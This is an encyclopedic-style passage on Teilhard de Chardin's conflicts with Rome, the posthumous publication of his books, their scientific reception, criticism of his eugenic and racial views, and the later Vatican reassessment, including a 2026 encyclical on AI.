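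He asked only for a reminder to be more careful, and even an official of the Holy Office thought him too severe. That June the Holy Office put four of Le Roy's books on the Index, but it only asked Ledóchowski for information about Teilhard. Ledóchowski praised Teilhard's scientific competence and promised a stricter review of his articles. According to Prats, the order both restricted and protected Teilhard, while Le Roy had no such protection.

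In 1933 Gemelli complained again, this time about a book review in which Teilhard called the evolutionary link between humans and primates settled. Two more theologians examined the review and objected. On March 8, 1934, Ledóchowski ordered Teilhard not to publish anything even remotely related to the subject until two censors "of sound doctrine" had read it.

In 1937 Teilhard visited the United States, where he received the Mendel Medal. He told reporters in Philadelphia that man had come from the animal kingdom, but that "he was not an animal". A Toronto newspaper ran the story under the headline "Jesuit Agrees with Darwin". An American Jesuit sent press clippings to Rome, and on April 16 Ledóchowski telegraphed another order to New York: "Tell de Chardin cease conferences; leave States". Teilhard was in France by April 19, so he had probably sailed before the telegram arrived.

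### The two refused books

Teilhard wrote *The Divine Milieu* in Tianjin in the winter of 1926–27, soon after he left Paris. The book returns to the argument of "Cosmic Life" that earthly work has religious value, and also considers what happens to people outside their control. Teilhard argues that people should fight illness and loss for as long as they can, and that what they cannot defeat can still bring them closer to God. The book describes God as present throughout the material world, which could support Bea's worry about pantheism, but Teilhard insisted that a person united with God remains distinct from him.

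*The Phenomenon of Man*, written between 1938 and 1940, sets out Teilhard's view of evolution as a whole. It starts by proposing that everything has an inside as well as the outside that physics measures. In humans the inside is consciousness, and in an atom it is too faint to detect. Teilhard argued that consciousness grows with complexity as atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and cells form animals. He explained this by two kinds of energy. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others at its own level, and "radial" energy draws it toward greater complexity. His main evidence was the nervous system, which becomes larger and more elaborate in many groups of animals, above all the primates.

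With humans, consciousness became able to reflect on itself. Teilhard compared the change to water coming to a boil, which heats gradually but changes state suddenly. Human thought then spread across the planet and formed what he called the noosphere, a layer of mind that covers the Earth as the biosphere of living things does. Le Roy and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky also used the term. Most species branch apart as they evolve, but Teilhard expected humans to converge because they live on a closed globe where they keep meeting and exchanging ideas.

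Teilhard thought that if convergence continues, human minds will eventually unite around a common center, which he called the Omega Point. He believed this union would preserve the individual persons that evolution had produced, and that only love could unite them in this way. He therefore concluded that the center must also be personal, and he identified it with Christ.

Each step in Teilhard's argument goes further than the evidence. Brains have grown in some lines of descent, but bacteria flourish without them and many parasites have become simpler. Nobody can measure radial energy or the "inside" he attributed to atoms. The Omega Point depends on his conviction that thought would not die out in a universe that had produced it, but the alternative could be true even though he found it absurd.

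Teilhard was now more cautious about Adam than he had been in 1922. Grumett cites a passage in which Teilhard says that for science the first human "is, and can only be, a crowd". The fossil record is too coarse to reveal a single couple, so science cannot rule one out.

### The refusals of the 1940s

Jesuit reviewers were still examining *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1945, although biographies date Rome's first refusal of the book to 1944. By then many people were reading Teilhard's work without official permission. From 1934 his friends had a duplicating machine that could make two or three hundred copies of a typescript. These copies got around the ban on publication, and the Holy Office could not easily put them on the Index.

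The copies also reached Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a French Dominican who taught in Rome and advised the Holy Office. In 1945 he warned that the book would certainly go on the Index if it were published. The next year he complained to Pope Pius XII that Teilhard was disregarding his superiors, and called him the main inspiration of current modernism. The complaint about his superiors had some basis, since Teilhard obeyed the ban on printing but his texts circulated in the hundreds. Teilhard had long rejected the charge of modernism. In his 1919 journal, quoted in a chronology by the British Teilhard Network, he wrote that modernists dissolve Christ in the world, while "I am trying to concentrate the world in Christ".

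In 1947 two allies, the theologian Henri de Lubac and Bruno de Solages, rector of the Institut Catholique in Toulouse, met Teilhard at Carmaux in southern France to help make *The Phenomenon of Man* acceptable to Rome. He left with a long list of corrections. He added a foreword that asks readers to treat the book purely as a scientific memoir, not as metaphysics or theology. Teilhard used "scientific" to mean a description of the whole phenomenon of man, including the mind, but few scientists would apply the word to the Omega Point.

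That April the new superior general, Jean-Baptiste Janssens, had discouraged him from seeking a chair at the Collège de France, where his friend Breuil taught. In October 1948 Janssens brought him to Rome. Prats finds that Teilhard's superiors had refused him the chair and permission to publish some months earlier, though biographies usually say he went to Rome to ask for both. In her view, Janssens wanted the Holy Office to meet a likable man. Teilhard soon suspected this and wrote that they were showing him around "like a harmless animal". Bea, whom the curia had asked to assess the book, declined to see him, explaining that he was busy, that they started from entirely different points of view, and that he would not risk so delicate a discussion in French.

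Any goodwill the visit won did not last. In December the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano* called Teilhard an "eminent theologian" in connection with his talk to young Catholic workers in France. The description caused alarm in Rome, and in January 1949 the paper printed a correction, which Teilhard heard the pope himself had ordered. The official answer in February barred him from standing for the Collège de France and from publishing *The Divine Milieu*, and allowed him to publish *The Phenomenon of Man* only if he changed it again. He kept circulating his typescripts. He told a friend that leaving the Jesuits would be suicide for his ideas, which made no sense to him apart from the Church.

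### Humani generis

In March 1949 Pius XII approved a commission to examine new religious thinking in France, and Bea took on the part concerning Teilhard. According to Kemp's *Humani Generis & Evolution* (2023), another member, Franz Hürth, had seen the manuscript of *The Phenomenon of Man* during the Jesuit review. The commission's work led to an encyclical, a letter from the pope to the whole Church, dated August 12, 1950. The pope named no one in it, but two paragraphs dealt directly with Teilhard's subject.

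In *Humani Generis*, Pius XII (1950) allowed experts to discuss whether the human body had evolved, as long as they did not treat the matter as proved and accepted that God creates each soul directly. He did not give Catholics the same freedom on polygenism, the view that humanity descends from more than one first couple, because it was "in no way apparent" how polygenism could fit with original sin.

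The drafters based their main argument more on St. Paul and the Council of Trent than on Genesis. They argued that if original sin is passed on by descent, people who did not descend from Adam could not have inherited it. They also tried to keep their claims narrow. Bea wanted wording that would not prejudge how fossil humans were related to living ones, and the final text allows for humanlike beings who died out before Adam.

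Kemp shows that Pius himself decided how firm the ban on polygenism would be. The commission's draft declared that polygenism could not be reconciled with dogma. The pope preferred a milder version by the Belgian Jesuit Édouard Dhanis, which he strengthened slightly. In 1955 he rejected a proposal to make it stricter. Catholics still could not hold polygenism, but he had not declared the conflict permanent.

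Teilhard wrote a short reply, which stayed unpublished. He argued that scientists can determine whether humans came from one evolutionary branch or several, but cannot identify a single original couple, so monogenism and polygenism are both ideas for theologians. He still thought descent from a single couple extremely unlikely, because the same mutation would have had to appear in two individuals at once and then spread, and the pair would have had to be fully human from the start.

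Kemp has proposed a way to reconcile Adam with a larger population. God might have given rational souls to two members of a group of about 5,000, and the pair's descendants might then have interbred with the rest until everyone was descended from the pair. Grumett objects that this contradicts the fourth proposition and the encyclical, which make Adam the first parent of all. Kemp's proposal also requires two people free of suffering and death in a world that already had both, which was one of Teilhard's objections in 1922.

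## New York, the posthumous books and the Church's judgment, 1951–2026

### The Wenner-Gren Foundation and South Africa

In 1950, the year of *Humani generis*, the French Academy of Sciences elected Teilhard a member. He was sixty-nine and had no settled home, because the Communists had taken power in China and his superiors did not want him in Paris. In December 1951, with their approval, he accepted a research post in New York at the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology. The Swedish industrialist Axel Wenner-Gren had endowed it ten years earlier as the Viking Fund.

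The fund had meant to send Teilhard to Africa in 1947 with a University of California expedition, but he had a heart attack that June and could not go. He went to South Africa in the summer of 1951 and again in 1953 to advise the foundation on which research to support. There he was interested in the fossils of australopithecines, relatives of humans that walked upright but had brains little larger than a chimpanzee's. Raymond Dart had described the first one in 1925, and many anatomists had dismissed it as an ape, partly because Piltdown suggested that the brain had developed first. The Piltdown hoax was exposed a few months after Teilhard's second trip.

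In an article published in the last months of his life, Teilhard argued that humans had probably originated in Africa. Many of his colleagues in Beijing had expected to find the origin in Central Asia, and he had spent his best years working there. Later fossil finds and genetic studies have supported his conclusion.

In New York he lived with the Jesuits of St. Ignatius Church on Park Avenue. He walked to his office and to the apartment of Rhoda de Terra, a friend who acted as his secretary. Grim and Tucker find no bitterness in his letters to Pierre Leroy from these years. In 1954 he saw France for the last time, visiting the painted caves at Lascaux with Leroy and stopping at Sarcenat, where he was born. He asked to move back permanently, and his superiors politely refused. They also refused to let him attend a paleontology congress in Paris the following spring.

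On Easter Sunday, April 10, 1955, Teilhard went to Mass at St. Patrick's Cathedral. At about six that evening he died of a heart attack in Rhoda de Terra's apartment, aged seventy-three. Biographers often repeat that he told friends on March 15 he hoped to die on Easter Sunday. He may well have said it, but the story became memorable only because he died that day.

A few friends came to the funeral. Leroy and a priest from St. Ignatius then took the body to the Jesuit novitiate at St. Andrew-on-Hudson, some sixty miles north. According to Time's review of a 1977 biography by the sisters Mary and Ellen Lukas, the ground was still frozen, and only gravediggers were present when he was finally buried. The Jesuits sold the property to the Culinary Institute of America in 1970, and the grave is now on the institute's campus.

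### How the books reached print

In July 1951, just before he left for South Africa, Teilhard bequeathed his writings to Jeanne Mortier, a laywoman in Paris who had read *The Divine Milieu* in typescript and had been copying and distributing his essays since about 1939. A Jesuit's papers normally go to his order, which could have withheld Teilhard's from publication. Biographers usually credit a fellow Jesuit, Raymond Jouve, with the idea of the bequest.

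That October Teilhard wrote to the superior general, Janssens, from Cape Town. He said he could not give up his own line of thought, but had stopped spreading his ideas and intended to remain a "child of obedience". He kept the rule against publishing. In his will, made three months earlier, he had arranged for someone else to publish his work after his death.

Teilhard's superiors controlled his books through his vow of obedience, which Mortier had not taken. Church law required lay Catholics to submit religious books for approval, but French courts did not enforce that requirement. They did enforce copyright, which passes from an author to his heir. Because a Jesuit in solemn vows takes a vow of poverty and owns nothing, a canon lawyer could have questioned whether Teilhard had anything to bequeath, but the order let the will stand.

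The Paris publisher Seuil published *Le Phénomène humain* in December 1955, without an imprimatur. Its opening pages listed a committee of scientists and, as patron, Marie-José, the former queen of Italy. *The Divine Milieu* followed in 1957, and the thirteenth and last volume of the collected works appeared in 1976. Volume ten, published in 1969, contains the note on original sin that had ended Teilhard's teaching career. *Le Phénomène humain* appeared in English as *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1959. Sarah Appleton-Weber's new translation came out in 1999 under the more literal title *The Human Phenomenon*.

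It cannot be the best-selling French book of all time, as some admirers claim, because *The Little Prince* has sold well over a hundred million copies. In the 1970s the Gregorian University in Rome, where Huarte had judged the note heretical in 1924, ranked Teilhard the most-read Catholic thinker of the previous ten years. By then the boom was fading. The French theologian Yves Congar told Time that Teilhard's influence was certainly diminishing, and the American writer Michael Novak thought he had suited the optimism of the 1960s.

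### Huxley and Medawar

Julian Huxley, a British biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, wrote the introduction to the 1959 translation. He had met Teilhard in Paris in 1946 and found that they had reached similar views independently. Both saw the history of matter, life and human culture as one continuous process that had become aware of itself in humans. Huxley also accepted that human groups, unlike most animal lineages, were converging, and he thought "noosphere" a useful name for the result. But he was not a Christian, and his praise for the book extends only up to the Omega Point. He wrote that he could not follow Teilhard all the way in his "gallant attempt" to reconcile the supernatural side of Christianity with evolution.

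Peter Medawar, a British immunologist who had just won a Nobel Prize, reviewed the book in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961. He called most of it nonsense and wrote of Teilhard that "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself".

Medawar's main complaint was that Teilhard used words such as energy, force and tension as metaphors, then drew conclusions as if they still had their exact meaning in physics. Radial energy was the worst case. Medawar suggested that it might be translated into "information", which engineers can define and measure, but he saw no reason to equate information with consciousness. The foreword, which was meant to satisfy Rome, also hurt Teilhard with scientists. It called the book a scientific memoir, and Medawar thought a scientist who makes that claim has to supply arguments that could turn out to be wrong.

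In 2014 the American philosopher Donald Viney examined Medawar's review and called its case "remarkably thin". He found that it misrepresented Teilhard in places and made elementary philosophical mistakes. Medawar's tone was unfair, and he spent little time on what Teilhard meant by a science that includes the mind, but his objection to radial energy stands.

Other biologists were divided too. Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the founders of modern evolutionary genetics, called Teilhard one of the great thinkers of the age. He read Teilhard's statement that life advances by "groping" as a description of mutation and natural selection. George Gaylord Simpson, who had named *Teilhardina*, liked Teilhard and respected his fossil work, but he thought the theory left no role for natural selection. Simpson argued that if Teilhard was right, the life's work of Huxley and Dobzhansky was meaningless,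 and he could not understand why they supported Teilhard. Simpson had the better reading of the book as a whole, because Teilhard was sure where groping would end, even if its details may be random.

### Eugenics and race

In 2017 the American theologian John Slattery raised a different charge. He argued that from the 1920s until his death Teilhard believed in a hierarchy of races and favored eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Slattery relied on Teilhard's own words:

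- In a letter of 1929 Teilhard asked whether the Chinese had the same human value as whites. Licent and many missionaries blamed a long pagan history for what they saw as Chinese inferiority, but Teilhard suspected that the cause was racial.
- In 1936 he wrote that the spiritual unity of humanity did not make races equal in their capacity to build the world, and that people should officially recognize this inequality.
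- In "Human Energy" (1937) he asked how far the earth should tolerate peoples who did not progress, and whether hospitals spent too much effort on "life's rejects".
- In *The Phenomenon of Man* he called for "a nobly human form of eugenics" to replace natural selection.

Slattery also cites a public debate after the war that touched on the Nazi experiments at Dachau. In Time's version, Teilhard shocked his listeners by arguing that people become fully human only once they have "tried everything to the very end". This remark comes from biographers, so it is weaker evidence than his own writings.

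John Haught, a Catholic theologian at Georgetown University, replied in the magazine *Commonweal* in 2019. He accused Slattery of treating a few stray remarks from an enormous body of writing as its center. Haught sees the center as the idea that true union makes persons more fully themselves, which he argues cannot justify racial domination. Other defenders point out that eugenics was respectable among scientists of the time. Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society when Medawar's review came out.

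That last defense is weaker for a priest than for Huxley. Pope Pius XI had condemned compulsory sterilization and eugenic bans on marriage in 1930, which gave Teilhard reason to hesitate. Haught is right that the argument for the Omega Point does not require a ranking of races. But the passages are more than stray remarks. They span more than a decade, and the call for eugenics is in his best-known book, where it follows from his belief that humans must now take charge of their own evolution. The 1929 letter is also hard to reconcile with the fact that he was then writing papers with Yang Zhongjian.

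### The decree and the warning

The Holy Office first tried to limit the circulation of the books with a decree on November 15, 1957. It ordered libraries, including those of religious orders, to remove the books, barred Catholic bookshops from selling them, and forbade translations. The decree had little effect on commercial publishers, and the English edition still came out two years later.

Opinion within the order had shifted. In 1961 the French Jesuit provincials, with Janssens's consent, asked Henri de Lubac to write about Teilhard's religious thought, and his book appeared in the spring of 1962. De Lubac admitted that Teilhard was often imprecise, but argued that the Omega Point already exists and draws the world toward itself, so Teilhard's God is not a product of evolution. He answered the charge of pantheism by pointing out that each person remains distinct in Teilhard's final union.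 He also traced the idea of a Christ who holds the universe together to St. Paul.

On June 30, 1962, the Holy Office issued a three-sentence warning, the *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ*. The *Monitum* notes that the books are "gaining a good deal of success". It sets aside all questions of natural science and declares that the works contain ambiguities and "even serious errors" that offend Catholic doctrine. It urges bishops, religious superiors, seminary rectors and university presidents to protect people's minds, especially those of the young, from Teilhard and his followers.

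The Holy Office did not name a single error or quote a passage. It also did not put the books on the Index, which still existed, or forbid ordinary Catholics to read them. *L'Osservatore Romano* published an article explaining Rome's reasons, though people often conclude that Rome never gave any. According to Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2018), a Jesuit institute in Brazil, its writer credited Teilhard with good intentions and useful work on fossils, but objected to his ideas about God's creative action, the relation between creation and redemption, and sin. These were largely the same objections raised in the 1920s.

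The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, opened that October. America's *Inquiry or inquisition* (2018) reports a theory that the warning was a political move to weaken Teilhard's influence at the council. The timing fits, but the success of the books and the publication of de Lubac's defense would be enough to explain the warning. In September 1963, with the council under way, the Diocese of Rome told the city's Catholic booksellers to withdraw his works.

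Some Catholic critics wanted Rome to go further. The German philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand wrote in 1967 that Teilhard sacrificed the individual soul to a cosmic process and turned Christ from a redeemer into a stage of evolution. De Lubac had a good answer to the first point, but the second is harder to answer because Teilhard never fully explained what Christ redeems people from if there was no Fall.

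### Praise without a withdrawal

Joseph Ratzinger, a German theologian who later became Pope Benedict XVI, took a middle position in *Introduction to Christianity* (1968). He credited Teilhard with an "important service" in restating St. Paul's ideas about Christ and the cosmos for a modern audience, and thought Teilhard had on the whole understood them correctly. But he had reservations about Teilhard's leaning toward biology.

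The Vatican had to restate its position in 1981, the centenary of Teilhard's birth. On May 12 Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the secretary of state, sent a letter on behalf of Pope John Paul II to a conference in Paris. He praised Teilhard as "a man seized by Christ in the depths of his being". Newspapers took this as a change of policy. The Holy See Press Office's *Teilhard de Chardin* (1981) prints the letter with a communiqué of July 11 that rejects this reading. The officials pointed to passages the newspapers had left out, in which Casaroli mentions "difficulties of conception and deficiencies of expression" and calls for critical study. But he did not mention serious errors, so the newspapers' reading was partly understandable.

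As pope, Benedict spoke in July 2009 of Teilhard's "great vision" of the universe as a living offering to God. His spokesman, Federico Lombardi, said that nobody would now dream of calling Teilhard a heterodox author whom people should not study. In November 2017 the members of the Pontifical Council for Culture, a Vatican department, unanimously approved a petition asking Pope Francis to waive the monitum, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Other supporters wanted Teilhard named a doctor of the Church, a title for its most important teachers.

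Francis did not publicly grant either request, but he praised Teilhard several times. He cited him in a footnote to his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*, and in Mongolia in 2023 he called Teilhard "often misunderstood". In March 2025 he described Teilhard's attempt at a dialogue with science as "daring and inspiring" but also "certainly partial and unfinished". That month the Vatican's publishing house issued a favorable biography by Prats with a preface by a cardinal. *Teilhard de Chardin’s Ideas Find Resonance Inside the Vatican*, a National Catholic Register article critical of these developments, calls them "an effective rehabilitation".

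As of late 2026, the monitum is not known to have been withdrawn, and the 1981 communiqué remains the last formal statement on it. The warning therefore still formally stands, but it has little practical force. The Church abolished the legal penalties of the Index in 1966, and a bishop who tried to keep seminarians from reading Teilhard today would have to justify doing so when the Vatican itself sells a book praising him.

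### Calculating machines

Teilhard wrote briefly about computers in "The Formation of the Noosphere", an essay he published in January 1947. He compared radio and television to a nervous system for humanity. He expected the new electronic calculating machines, which handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second, to relieve people of tedious mental work and to transform research by speeding up thought. He saw these machines as part of the process by which human minds were joining together.

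Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on artificial intelligence, on May 25 of that year. None of its headings names Teilhard, although one covers transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, the American theologian and Franciscan sister Ilia Delio (2026) objects to the pope's statement that people's duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". She thinks "remain" treats human nature as finished, whereas Teilhard saw people as still becoming human, partly through technology. She objects to the pope's metaphysics, so a footnote citing Teilhard, like the one in *Laudato si'*, would not satisfy her. She also credits Teilhard with distinguishing transhumanism from his own "ultrahumanism". Teilhard wrote about the "ultra-human", but today's transhumanist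 movement took shape after his death, so much of the contrast is Delio's own.

The Irish Catholic writer Seán O’Conaill, in *Does ‘Humanness’ Evolve?*, replies that Leo was asking people to protect their humanity and also expects them to change through faith. O’Conaill adds that if being human is still evolving, the first Christians were less human than people today, and so perhaps was Jesus. Teilhard held that the Jesus of the Gospels and the Omega Point are the same person. This places Jesus at the end of history as well as in the middle of it, but does not settle whether people born later can become more human than his disciples were.
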